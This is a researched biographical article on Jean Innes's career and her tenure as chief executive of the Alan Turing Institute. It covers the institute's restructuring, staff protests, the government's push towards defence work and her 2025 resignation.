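# Jean Innes: career from HM Treasury and industry to chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute

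## What did Jean Innes do before leading the Alan Turing Institute?

Jean Innes is a British executive who trained as a chemist, spent more than a decade at the UK's finance ministry and then worked at Amazon, the property website Rightmove and the AI company Faculty. She became chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute in July 2023. In September 2025 she announced that she was stepping down (*Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down*, Times Higher Education, 2025).

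The Alan Turing Institute is the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence, a charity that the government set up with a group of universities in 2015. About three-quarters of its income in the year to March 2025 was public money. Of the £48.97m total, £24.16m came from government grants and £12.94m from government contracts, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE*. The public share was similar in the year to March 2023, the last before Innes arrived, but much more of it came from grants (£32.13m, against £5.63m from contracts).

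The Institute's purpose has shifted since Innes led it. In 2026 a panel reviewed the Institute's work on behalf of its main public funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* lists what the panel wanted, starting with a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence. The panel judged value for money "not yet satisfactory". By the end of November reviewers saw "positive progress" on this, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026).

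Nearly everything on record about Innes's earlier career comes from short biographies published by her employers, a partner university and event organisers. People or their press offices usually supply such texts, and several of these share whole phrases, so agreement between them is weak evidence. Of the facts below, only her Cambridge doctorate and her seat on the board of a housing data company have some support from outside the biographies.

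### Chemistry

Innes earned a BSc at Imperial College London and a PhD at Cambridge, both in chemistry, and then won a Lindemann Fellowship for postdoctoral work at Stanford University. The World Economic Forum's *Jean Innes*, a profile from her time at Faculty, names the fellowship. Other biographies mention only a fellowship or postdoctoral studies.

The Lindemann fellowship pays for early-career scientists to do research at an American institution without having to take a paid job there. The English-Speaking Union, a British educational charity, has run it since March 1972 on a legacy from Brigadier Charles Lindemann. Bartram's *Applications for the 2020-2022 Lindemann Trust Fellowships are now open!* advertised up to five grants a year, each worth $50,000 annually for two years. Research Professional News' *The funder sponsoring two-year postdocs Stateside* gives the usual number as four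 or five. The University of Cambridge's *Lindemann Trust fellowships* (2023) lists up to three for the round that closed in February 2024, and the University of St Andrews' undated *Lindemann Trust Fellowships* also gives three, for one year each. The terms have clearly varied, and none of these notices can be tied to the 1990s, when Innes probably held the award, but none gives a figure higher than five a year for candidates from all the physical sciences and mathematics.

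*Dispiroketals in synthesis*, a 1997 paper by Innes, Edwards and Ley, probably shows what kind of chemist she was. It describes how they turned myo-inositol, a common sugar-like compound, into just one of the two mirror-image forms of conduritol B, a related ring-shaped molecule. In a single step, their reagent both shielded parts of an intermediate compound from later reactions and let them separate that compound's mirror-image forms. The paper was part 23 of a series, and it cites a 1995 review of the same chemistry that J. E. Innes wrote with Steven Ley, Paul Edwards and two others.

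The evidence strongly suggests, but does not confirm, that Jean E. Innes the chemist is Jean Innes the chief executive. The paper also cites a 1996 University of Cambridge PhD thesis by J. E. Innes. Companies House's *Company Overview for HOUSEMARK LTD (03822761)* lists a Jean Elizabeth Innes as a former director. She is probably the future chief executive, whom the World Economic Forum credits with both a Housemark directorship and a Cambridge doctorate in chemistry. If so, the first name, middle initial, subject and university all match, but a biography that names the thesis or any publication is missing.

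If the match is right, it also supplies a date, which is useful because the biographies give none for anything before July 2023.

### HM Treasury

After Stanford, Innes returned to the UK and joined HM Treasury, the country's finance and economics ministry. The Treasury controls public spending and sets the direction of economic policy, according to the Centre for Science and Policy at Cambridge. Innes held various policy posts there and finished as a deputy director, which is the first grade of the senior civil service and usually means running a policy team. Her work involved several ministers, other public bodies and outside groups, according to her Alan Turing Institute biography, which gives the fullest account of these years but covers them in one sentence.

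Two official texts differ on how long she stayed. The Institute gives 12 years, while London Tech Week's *Dr Jean Innes*, a speaker's biography for a conference session in June 2025, gives 14. The surrounding passage is almost word for word the same in both, so one text very likely derives from the other, with the figure changed either as a correction or by mistake. Neither text gives start or end dates that would settle it.

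The thesis allows a rough estimate of when Innes worked at the Treasury. If she went to Stanford soon after 1996 and stayed for one or two years, she would have joined the Treasury in about 1997 or 1998 and left sometime between 2009 and 2012, depending on which length of service is right. HM Treasury's *Organisation Chart* (2012), from October of that year, is consistent with this, as it names more than 60 deputy directors and Innes is not among them. Her absence doesn't prove that she had left, because the chart might also omit civil servants on loan to other departments.

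The public record does not show which subjects she worked on at the Treasury, and these matter more than the dates. A Treasury deputy director could be responsible for almost anything the state taxes or pays for. In 2012 separate deputy directors covered debt and reserves management; energy, environment and agriculture; housing and planning; and defence, diplomacy and intelligence. The size of the job also varied. HM Treasury's *HMT senior staff pay data* (2013) lists salaries totalling £338,607 for the staff under the deputy director for housing and planning, and £852,197 for those under the deputy director for VAT and international excise. That release omits the names of nearly all deputy directors, so it would not identify Innes's post even if she had still been there. No biography lists her subjects either. The missing detail is a loss because the Treasury job was by far her longest before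 the Institute, and experience of spending control would have prepared her differently for running a publicly funded body than, say, experience of tax policy.

### Amazon and Rightmove

Innes then moved into business. The biographies list her employers in reverse chronological order, which puts Amazon after the Treasury and Rightmove after Amazon, but they don't give dates for either job.

At Amazon, Innes was Head of Commercial Relationships in the UK retail business. The title suggests she dealt with suppliers or brands, though no biography identifies them or gives the size of her team. The Institute adds that she "gained early insight into the deployment of AI at scale" in this role. This seems to mean that she saw Amazon's use of AI across its shop from the commercial side, as nobody credits her with building or running the systems.

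Innes's technical work was at Rightmove, the UK's largest property search website, where she was Director of Consumer Data. According to the World Economic Forum, she set up the company's first machine learning team (machine learning is software that finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer) and also led its analytics function and consumer business. According to CogX's *Jean Innes*, a speaker's page for a technology event, she first worked out what the company wanted from machine learning, then built a team to deliver it. The team made new commercial tools from terabytes of unstructured data, which is material that does not come in neat tables, such as free text or images.

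The new team she reportedly built at Rightmove, which had never done machine learning, is the strongest item in her record as a manager of AI work. The biographies do not name the tools, the size of the team or how much the tools earned, and there is no account from Rightmove to compare them with. The achievement is plausible for a data director and nothing contradicts it, but the claim rests on biographies that appeared later in connection with her job at Faculty.

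### Faculty and the outside roles

Innes was Director of Transformation and Strategy at Faculty, a London company that builds AI and data science systems for businesses and government. According to the Institute's biography, she managed data science and machine learning projects for public and private clients, many of them in the built environment (buildings and infrastructure). The biography doesn't name the clients or projects. This was her last full-time job before the Institute, based on the University of Edinburgh Bayes Centre's report of her appointment in *Partner News* (2023), which lists Faculty first among her past employers.

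She was also technology adviser to the Infrastructure Council of the World Economic Forum, which holds the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos. The Institute, the Bayes Centre and London Tech Week all mention this role, but the Forum's own profile of Innes does not, perhaps because it predates the appointment. There is no record of how long she advised the council or on what subjects.

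Innes's best-documented post was a part-time one as a non-executive director of Housemark, a membership organisation that provides data analytics to social housing providers. Non-executive directors oversee an organisation without managing it from day to day. Her focus was data and technology, according to the World Economic Forum. Companies House records that she joined the board on 12 March 2019 and left it on 17 January 2024. These dates come from a statutory register, so they are more reliable than anything in the biographies. The register does not help much with the rest of the timeline, because it gives her occupation only as "Director", which would fit either Rightmove or Faculty in 2019.

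These jobs all involved property or infrastructure. Rightmove lists homes for sale and rent, many of Faculty's clients were in buildings and infrastructure, the Forum's council dealt with infrastructure, and Housemark serves social landlords. Innes had applied data science to property before joining the Institute, mostly from the management side. The biographies mention no academic post after Stanford and no earlier job as a chief executive. They also mention no work on defence or national security, the field ministers would push the Institute towards in 2025, but they describe her Treasury years so briefly that she may have done some then.

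Innes kept the Housemark seat for her first six months or so at the Institute.

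## Why was Innes appointed in 2023, and what did Innes change at the Institute?

The Alan Turing Institute announced Innes's appointment in July 2023, and she started the same month. The Institute had published a new strategy four months earlier, and most of her work in office was carrying it out.

### The appointment

Two people involved in choosing Innes explained the decision. Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser to the government, was an independent member of the selection panel. He called Innes "the outstanding candidate" to lead the Institute, "working closely with the outstanding scientists and scientific advisory groups", according to the Bayes Centre's *The Alan Turing Institute appoints Jean Innes as new CEO* (2023). Doug Gurr, who chaired the Institute's board of trustees, praised her "impressive track record in applying research to real-world problems" and said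 it was a pivotal time for AI regulation and the Institute's new strategy. Neither said who else had applied, so their comments don't show how close the contest was.

Innes succeeded Adrian Smith, a statistician who had led the Institute since 2018 and had also been president of the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, since 2020. When Smith was appointed, the chair at the time, Howard Covington, cited Smith's "formidable academic record" first, then his experience of running research organisations and working with government, according to the Institute of Mathematical Statistics notice *Adrian Smith appointed to lead UK’s Alan Turing Institute*. Both chief executives had worked in government, Smith in a more senior role as a director general for science and research. The main difference is that Smith came from the top of academic science, whereas Innes had spent her recent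 career in business.

The choice suggests that the board wanted a manager to reorganise the Institute and expected other people to lead the science. Neither Gurr nor Vallance put it that way, but this reading fits how the Institute had divided its top jobs. In 2021 it had created the post of chief scientist for Mark Girolami, a Cambridge engineering professor, who took charge of its scientific strategy, according to the University of Cambridge Department of Engineering's *Professor Mark Girolami selected as Chief Scientist of The Alan Turing Institute*. Smith had held the titles of Institute Director and chief executive, while Innes was only chief executive.

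Innes had fewer advisory groups to work with than Vallance's remark implies. The board had stood down its Scientific Advisory Board in 2021–22 and had not revived it by March 2024, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024). By then a second committee, which advised the chief executive on research and innovation, no longer existed either. This probably made Innes rely more on Girolami and the science directors who joined in 2024.

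### The strategy she inherited

Turing 2.0 was first the name of a strategy and later of the reorganisation that followed from it. Smith and Gurr wrote the forewords to the Alan Turing Institute's *Turing 2.0* (2023), which came out in March 2023, so Innes did not choose its direction. The Institute committed itself to three "grand challenges": health, environment and sustainability, and defence and national security. Each had to pass three tests:

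- The problem had to matter greatly to society or the economy.
- Data science and AI had to be capable of transforming the field.
- The UK had to be in a position to build a lasting competitive advantage.

The Institute applied the third test loosely to defence. It could point to British patient data, medical research and research charities for health, but for defence it argued that the UK needs its own capability. That is a reason to do the work, but it doesn't show that the country has an advantage in it.

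The Institute planned to divide each grand challenge, such as better health, into "missions", each with a clear target that a group of projects could reach together. A grand challenge is too broad to act on, and a single research project rarely changes much by itself. The Institute also wanted each mission to cover every stage from basic research to people using the result, because its earlier programmes had often worked separately from one another.

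When Innes arrived, an outside panel was reviewing the Institute for the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the part of UKRI that pays the Institute's core funding. The five-yearly review ran from May to December 2023. In EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), the panel expressed confidence in the approach of "the incoming CEO and chair" and supported the tighter focus. It also found that the strategy was at an early stage and asked for a business plan and a way of delivering it, which Innes was largely responsible for producing.

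### Four directors and £100 million

In early 2024 the Institute appointed four directors of science and innovation, all of them men, which drew objections from staff. Carter's *Alan Turing Institute Appoints New Directors to Tackle Societal Issues* gives their posts and backgrounds. Marc Deisenroth, a machine learning professor at University College London, became director for environment and sustainability. Aldo Faisal, a professor of AI and neuroscience at Imperial College London, took health. Tim Watson, who directed a cyber security centre at Loughborough University and had already run the Institute's defence programme, took defence and national security. Andrew Duncan, a mathematician from Imperial, took fundamental research. Each director was to choose the missions for his area later that year.

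Of this team of four, only Watson still appears among the scientific leaders in the Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025), which the chair signed in December 2025. In *New Turing Programme Aims to Harness AI for National Priorities*, Horton (2025) counts three directors and the chief technology officer among recent departures. The chief technology officer, Jonathan Starck, had stayed for about seven months. Neither source gives the reasons, but three of the four areas changed leaders while the Institute was still setting up its missions.

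The Institute's funding became more stable when EPSRC awarded it £100m of core funding for the five years from April 2024 to March 2029. The government had announced the sum in the March 2024 Budget. One of the Institute's annual reports dates the formal award to April, and the next year's dates it to May. The grant started at £18m a year, 80% more than the £10m of core funding in 2023–24, and rises by £1m annually to £22m. The Institute had not had a multi-year settlement since 2015, and it blamed short-term funding for some of its earlier lack of focus.

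The panel had attached four conditions to any such grant: a new governance structure, clarity about what Turing 2.0 would do and achieve, a business plan for carrying it out, and a five-year financial plan. It found that financial oversight could not provide assurance about how the Institute spent all its public money. Tony Blair and William Hague had recommended winding down the Institute's functions because it had not kept the UK at the cutting edge of AI, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024).

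Innes called governance the most crucial condition, and the Institute had changed its governance rules by February 2024. Until then, each founding university could appoint a trustee directly. Under the new rules, a university proposes candidates and the board decides. There must be at least as many independent trustees as university nominees, and the independent chair has the casting vote. In June 2024 the board updated its rules on delegation, leaving day-to-day decisions to the chief executive.

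It is unclear how much credit Innes deserves for the £100m grant. The review began before she joined and judged five years of work under her predecessors. But she led the executive team while the Institute was meeting the panel's conditions, and Gurr later listed the grant first when thanking her.

### How the reorganisation worked

Innes reorganised the research first, then the support teams. In her section of the 2024–25 annual report, she wrote that the Institute had reviewed more than 100 research projects in the year to March 2025. It decided that 78 did not fit the new direction and would be closed, completed, or spun out to a new or existing organisation.

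An earlier figure was much lower. Slashdot's *Alan Turing Institute Plans Revamp in Face of Criticism and Technological Change* quotes a press interview from around March 2025, in which the plan was to shut or offload almost a quarter of 101 projects. That figure may leave out projects that the Institute let run to their end. Or the article may have confused the projects kept with the projects dropped, since 101 minus 78 leaves 23, which is almost a quarter. The later figure is the better one to use because Innes put her name to it, and it implies that roughly 23 projects survived.

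The remaining work formed five missions. One uses AI to defend power grids, water systems and transport networks against cyberattacks. Its researchers are building a tool that imitates an industrial control system to find out what malicious software was designed to do. Two environmental missions cover forecasting weather and sea ice and cutting emissions from transport and industry. The health mission builds "digital twins" of patients' hearts, computer models that doctors could use to plan treatment. The fifth develops faster simulations of physical systems. A smaller unit answers requests for work on society and policy.

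Innes justified the change by arguing that the Institute had spread itself too thinly. She called this the "crucial lesson" of its first ten years and said a national institute should do a few things that nobody else could do at the same scale. She added that closing a project was no reflection on its quality. She also correctly noted that the board had set the direction, in line with EPSRC's conditions. But her team picked the projects and ran the process.

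Finance was another reason for change, although Innes did not mention it in that statement. The Institute spent £8.8m more than it received in 2023–24 and £9.2m more in 2024–25, and its total funds fell from £46.3m to £28.3m over the two years. The trustees attributed the second deficit to starting new projects while still reviewing the old ones. They expected the restructuring to return the Institute to surplus, but warned that income from other grants would drop first as old projects ended.

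Critics doubted that a narrower institute could still be a national one. Harin Sellahewa, a computing professor at the University of Buckingham, told Times Higher Education in September 2025 that the change could "exclude many researchers and academics" from the Institute's work. Before the cuts, the review panel had heard from researchers who already felt shut out, but it still concluded that the Institute should concentrate on problems too complex for any single university. Both views can be right, because a focused institute may produce more while involving fewer people.

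The effect on jobs is less clear than the effect on projects. In October 2024 the Institute began a redundancy consultation covering about 140 of its 440 staff. In 2025 it told around 50 of more than 400 employees that they were at risk of redundancy, according to Guardian reports cited in Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute*. Staff at risk may keep their jobs, so neither figure is a count of people who left.

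There is no public total for departures. The accounts to March 2025 record termination payments totalling £160,437 to 13 people, compared with £34,294 to nine people the year before. The Institute set aside a further £140,915 for staff it had already given notice. Some of the 13 may have left for reasons unrelated to the restructuring, and other staff will have left without a payment. Average staff numbers barely changed, from 438 to 433, but science and innovation staff rose from 117 to 144, while the staff supporting them fell from 205 to 175. Most of the 2025 restructuring came after these accounts closed.

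### Defence work before ministers asked for more

Defence was already one of the Institute's three priorities, and a growing one, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, demanded in July 2025 that the Institute put defence first. The Institute had worked with the Ministry of Defence, the intelligence agencies GCHQ and MI5, and the government's defence laboratory since 2017. It also had research centres for defence AI, cyber defence, and security policy on new technology.

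The Institute's accounts give a rough measure of the size of its defence and security programme, which runs through a subsidiary, Turing Innovations Limited. The subsidiary brought in £10.3m of the Institute's £45.0m income (23%) in 2023–24 and £14.4m of £49.0m (29%) the following year. These figures slightly understate defence and security income, since about £1m from Singapore's defence research organisation went directly to the charity in the second year. Demand from defence customers may explain the growth as much as any decision by Innes, but the growth came before Kyle's letter.

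The main restructuring decisions also came before Peter Kyle's letter, although Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* credits the letter with the transformation and the loss of 78 projects. Innes described the shift to fewer projects in the interview around March 2025, and she placed the decisions on the 78 in the financial year that ended that month. Even the mission to protect critical infrastructure, which the Institute presented as new in October 2025, closely matches an example in the 2023 strategy.

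Turing 2.0 had ranked the three challenges equally, but Kyle wanted the Institute's other work to support defence and national security. Innes and Gurr agreed to "step up" defence work in a reply published on 15 August 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure*. They said the Institute had a duty "at this time of national need" to use its abilities to protect the country. The programme that followed in October still included missions for health and the environment.

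### What Innes said about AI

Innes's public statements were mostly about the Institute and what AI could do for the country. When she was appointed in July 2023, she spoke of using AI to make society "healthier, safer, more sustainable and more prosperous". Welcoming the four directors in early 2024, she said she hoped powerful new technologies would help solve society's greatest challenges. That spring, she described the five-year funding as "a foundation for longer term planning" in a statement UKRI published with the review.

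In the interview around March 2025, she argued that rapid advances in AI had overtaken an institute founded for data science. She said it needed "a big strategic shift" towards a small number of problems with "an impact in the real world". On 10 June 2025, she was on the main stage at London Tech Week for a session called "How AI Can Tackle the World's Biggest Challenges", but only the session's title is available.

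Much of this was the Institute's standard language. The line about a healthier and safer society repeats Smith's foreword to Turing 2.0 almost exactly. Innes wrote in the 2024–25 annual report of AI "in the hands of our public servants" improving decisions and productivity, and Horton quotes Girolami using nearly the same words in October 2025. Such statements are therefore weak evidence of what Innes personally thought, though they show the Institute's message well.

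Very little is on record about Innes's views on AI safety. In these statements she does not name a specific danger from AI or take a position on how to regulate it, and none of them was evidence to Parliament. The closest she comes is a remark in the 2024–25 report that people can shape AI's effects "through the choices we make". Smith had been more specific in 2023, listing bias, misuse and misleading claims among the problems to tackle. The Institute's researchers published work on AI ethics and security while Innes was in charge, but this does not show her own views.

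## Why did Innes leave in 2025?

Innes resigned on 27 August 2025. The technology secretary had questioned less than two months earlier whether the Institute had the right executive team, and staff had complained to the Charity Commission that August. She and the board presented her exit as a handover at the end of the reorganisation. Pressure from ministers explains the timing better, although neither she nor the board gave it as a reason.

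### Staff protests in 2024

Staff first protested in early 2024 over who got the top science jobs. More than 180 of them signed a letter criticising the lack of gender diversity among senior leaders after the Institute chose four men as its new directors, according to BusinessCloud. The signatories made up about 40% of the workforce. Three of the four directors had resigned by May 2025, which gave the Institute another chance to appoint women, but the six scientific leaders listed in the Alan Turing Institute's 2024–25 annual report also all appear to be men.

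In December 2024, two months after the Institute began consulting on redundancies, 93 staff, about one in five employees, wrote to the board that they lacked confidence in the leadership team. The BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* gives the number. Their complaints covered governance, transparency, diversity, strategy and the coming job cuts. According to Westminster Brief's *Science and Innovation*, a peer raised the letter in the House of Lords on 19 May 2025, quoted its claim of a "catastrophic decline in trust" and said staff had also questioned whether the Institute was viable.

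About half as many people signed this letter as the first one, but that doesn't mean discontent had eased. Staff take a bigger risk by declaring no confidence in their managers, especially when those managers are deciding whose jobs to cut. The publicly quoted passages criticise the leadership without singling out Innes, but she had led it for 17 months.

The government declined to step in, telling the Lords that the Institute was independent and was handling the changes internally. Patrick Vallance, who had sat on the panel that chose Innes and was now a minister, pointed to governance and programme problems that the 2023 review had found, according to Parallel Parliament's *Science and Innovation* (2025). Those problems predated Innes's tenure and explain why the Institute needed reform, but they don't show whether staff trusted the people carrying it out.

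Someone also complained anonymously to UKRI. The Institute said an independent investigation of that complaint had found no concerns. UKRI said it had not investigated the complaint itself and had passed it to the Institute's whistleblowing team, according to Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025). Both statements can be true if the Institute brought in an outside investigator, but the findings of an investigator it chose would be weaker evidence than those of an inquiry by UKRI, its funder.

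### Kyle's letter of July 2025

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wrote to the Institute's chair, Doug Gurr, in early July 2025. The prime minister had recently committed the UK to a NATO target of spending 5% of national income on defence and security by 2035. News outlets have summarised the letter differently.

He wanted the Institute to "reform itself further to prioritise its defence, national security and sovereign capabilities". Sovereign capabilities are technologies that the UK controls itself. Computer Weekly quoted him as saying that the Institute's other work "would need to be reoriented to support this renewed focus".

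Kyle was milder on funding than many reports suggest. He wrote that the Institute "should continue to receive the funding needed to implement reforms and deliver Turing ...", whereas UKTN's *CEO of Britain's national AI body resigns*, for example, describes a threat to pull government money unless the Institute switched to defence. *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence* (Villegas, 2025) reports that Kyle also promised to keep research funding from defence and national security at its current level for three years and to place more defence and security staff inside the Institute. But he made further investment depend on "delivery of the vision" and said the government could review the longer-term funding in 2026. This was still strong pressure on a charity that depended on public money.

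Kyle urged "careful consideration" of whether the Institute had an appropriate executive team, one that "possesses a relevant background and sector knowledge to lead this transition". The Guardian's *Head of UK’s beleaguered Alan Turing Institute resigns* (2025) interpreted this as indicating a need for new leadership, and the BBC interpreted it as a suggestion to overhaul the team. None of the quoted passages names Innes or asks for a new chief executive. Even so, Innes was badly placed to meet Kyle's criteria, since her published biographies mention no defence or security work. The Institute's defence director, Tim Watson, was not on the main executive team but on a science team that supported it.

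Innes and Gurr accepted the demand on defence but left the one on leadership largely open. In their published reply of 15 August, they promised stronger relationships with the defence and security communities "at executive and board level", according to Times Higher Education, but this didn't commit anyone to leaving. Health and environment work would continue where it served the government's aims and the interests of private and charitable funders.

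### The complaint to the Charity Commission

In the second week of August, a whistleblowing complaint that a group of employees had sent to the Charity Commission became public. The staff accused the leadership of misusing public funds, failing to deliver the charity's mission and presiding over a "toxic internal culture", according to Electronic Specifier's *CEO of Alan Turing Institute steps down amid strategic shift*. They also criticised a lack of transparency over spending and described a culture "defined by fear and defensiveness", DIGIT reports. They said they had already taken their concerns to the leadership and that "no meaningful action has been taken". Citing Kyle's remarks on funding, they warned that losing the £100m grant could cause the Institute to collapse.

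Innes and Gurr told staff that they had not seen the complaint. They wrote that they were committed to "honesty, integrity and transparency", linked to the Institute's whistleblowing guidelines and acknowledged that recent months had been "challenging". They did not directly address the accusations of retaliation and defensiveness, according to the BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus*. The whistleblowers, who stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs, called the response "just talk, no action".

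A commentary in UnHerd (2025) was harsher on the complainants than on the managers, attributing the complaint to staff who resented losing their projects and faced redundancy. The Institute had dropped work on online safety, the housing crisis and health inequality, and was cutting jobs, so some probably did have that motive, though their allegations could still be true.

The Charity Commission first said it was assessing the concerns to see whether it had a role. By 5 September it had opened a regulatory compliance case, which is not a finding of wrongdoing. The case was still at an early stage when Innes announced her exit, so an adverse ruling cannot have been the cause. It isn't clear how the case ended, so the allegations should be treated as unproven. The closest official finding on money is the 2023 review panel's doubt about the Institute's financial oversight, which concerns weak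 controls rather than misuse and mostly covers the years before Innes.

### The resignation

The Institute's annual report gives 27 August as the date Innes resigned, 12 days after the reply to Kyle. The Institute announced her resignation on 4 September. Innes called it "a great honour" to have led the Institute through a new strategy and a major reorganisation. With that work ending, she said, "now is the right time for new leadership". Gurr thanked her for a "major contribution" and said the board wanted a successor who would increase the Institute's "capacity and expertise in defence and national security".

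Innes agreed to stay until the reorganisation finished later that year, which UKTN took to mean the end of 2025. The exact date she left is not on record. The annual report, which Gurr signed in December, still lists her as chief executive and "currently working notice", so she probably left around the turn of the year. It is also unclear what she has done since.

Kyle became business and trade secretary in a cabinet reshuffle within days of the announcement, and Liz Kendall replaced him as technology secretary, but the policy stayed the same. On 18 September Vallance told the Lords in a written answer that "further steps are needed" to narrow the Institute's work and restated the aims of Kyle's letter, according to Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025). Innes would probably have faced the same demands if she had waited for a new minister.

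### Planned exit, ministers or staff?

Some evidence supports the official explanation that Innes left because the reorganisation was nearly complete. She did not walk out, and she had already made most of the large decisions. In October the Institute announced a new research programme and described it as the conclusion of the transformation, much as Innes had said it would be.

But a long-planned handover would normally have a successor ready, or at least a search well advanced. The board was only starting its search when it announced the resignation, and it later needed an acting chief executive. Gurr did not mention any change in management in his August letter to staff. The board had not settled its defence plans either. By October it had asked Blythe Crawford, a former air commodore who had run the UK's Air and Space Warfare Centre, to advise on how to support the government's ambitions,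 with recommendations due in November, according to Horton. The end of the reorganisation probably determined when Innes would leave, but it does not explain well why she resigned that August.

The case for ministerial pressure is stronger. When the news came out, government sources pointed the Guardian to Kyle's letter. In its published comment, the science department repeated his demand for "value for money and maximum impact for taxpayers". The board also said that the next chief executive would have to work more closely with defence and security partners and strengthen the leadership's expertise in that field. These requirements closely match what Kyle had asked for in July.

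This evidence has limits. The Institute was legally independent and its board appointed the chief executive, so Kyle could press for a change but could not make it himself. Anonymous government sources also had a reason to present the resignation as a result of the minister's action. No public document records Kyle, Gurr or anyone else telling Innes to go.

Staff discontent explains less about the timing, because the board kept Innes in post for eight months after 93 employees declared their lack of confidence. The complaint to the Charity Commission came much closer to the resignation and may have influenced it. Its effect is hard to separate from that of Kyle's letter, which the complainants used to argue that the Institute was in danger. Most likely, the protests had weakened Innes before July, and she had little chance of keeping the job once the minister who controlled much of the Institute's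 funding also questioned its leadership.

### Staff and academics who wanted something else

Some employees thought Innes's departure would change too little. One told Times Higher Education that "Jean's sudden resignation alone won't fix the Turing" because some board members and executives had been there for many years before her (*UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*, 2025). The employee had consulted colleagues and wanted the leadership "fully refreshed". The point about long service is fair, since Gurr had co-signed the strategy that Innes inherited and Girolami had been chief scientist since 2021. Replacing only the chief executive left in place people who shared responsibility for the decisions that staff disliked.

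Outside the Institute, criticism was mainly about defence. Harin Sellahewa, the Buckingham computing professor who feared that a narrower institute would shut researchers out, was the only academic in the Science Media Centre's expert reaction to the news that Innes was leaving. Without mentioning her, he argued that the Institute could not make a lasting impact on the world's most pressing problems if it limited itself to defence and a few projects in health and the environment.

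Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said a defence focus was not "inherently problematic", but that it was wrong to use it as "cover for broader institutional failure". He also wanted the Institute to advise the government on ethics and regulation, and called near-exclusive defence work "a perversion" of its original mission. The Institute replied that it would continue high-impact work on health and the environment. Louis Mosley, the head of Palantir UK, which sells data software to the armed forces, welcomed the shift towards defence and said the country was in an AI arms race.

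These objections would have applied to any chief executive who carried out Kyle's instructions.

### What followed

Girolami became acting chief executive after Innes left and was due to return to his job as chief scientist once the board found a permanent successor, according to Briefly's *Turing Institute Chief Scientist takes acting CEO role*. He was one of the long-serving executives, although some staff had asked the institute to replace its entire leadership. George Williamson took over in 2026.

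UKRI published a midterm review of the Institute at the start of April 2026, according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute deemed unsatisfactory in review* (2026). The panel found strong foundations and "clear evidence of scientific excellence", but was dissatisfied with the Institute's strategic alignment and value for money. It also asked for stronger governance, a more transparent way of setting priorities, and board seats for important stakeholders.

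Some of this counts against Innes's record. The Institute rewrote its governance rules early in her tenure, yet two years later reviewers still wanted improvements. They also asked the Institute to bring back external scientific advice. Innes inherited the lack of such advice, but the recommendation implies that it continued during her tenure. She shares responsibility for both failings with the board, which set the strategy and controlled its own membership.

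Innes is harder to blame for the finding on strategic alignment. The panel wanted a single mission with defence at its core, but the board and EPSRC had asked her to deliver a strategy with three equal priorities. Ministers changed those priorities less than two months before she resigned.

UKRI gave the Institute until September 2026 to produce a plan and measures of success, which independent assessors would then examine. On 30 November, Times Higher Education reported "positive progress" on value for money. That finding probably comes from this assessment, although the article calls it a midterm review. Innes's successors produced the plan, but they worked with the smaller set of projects she had left them.
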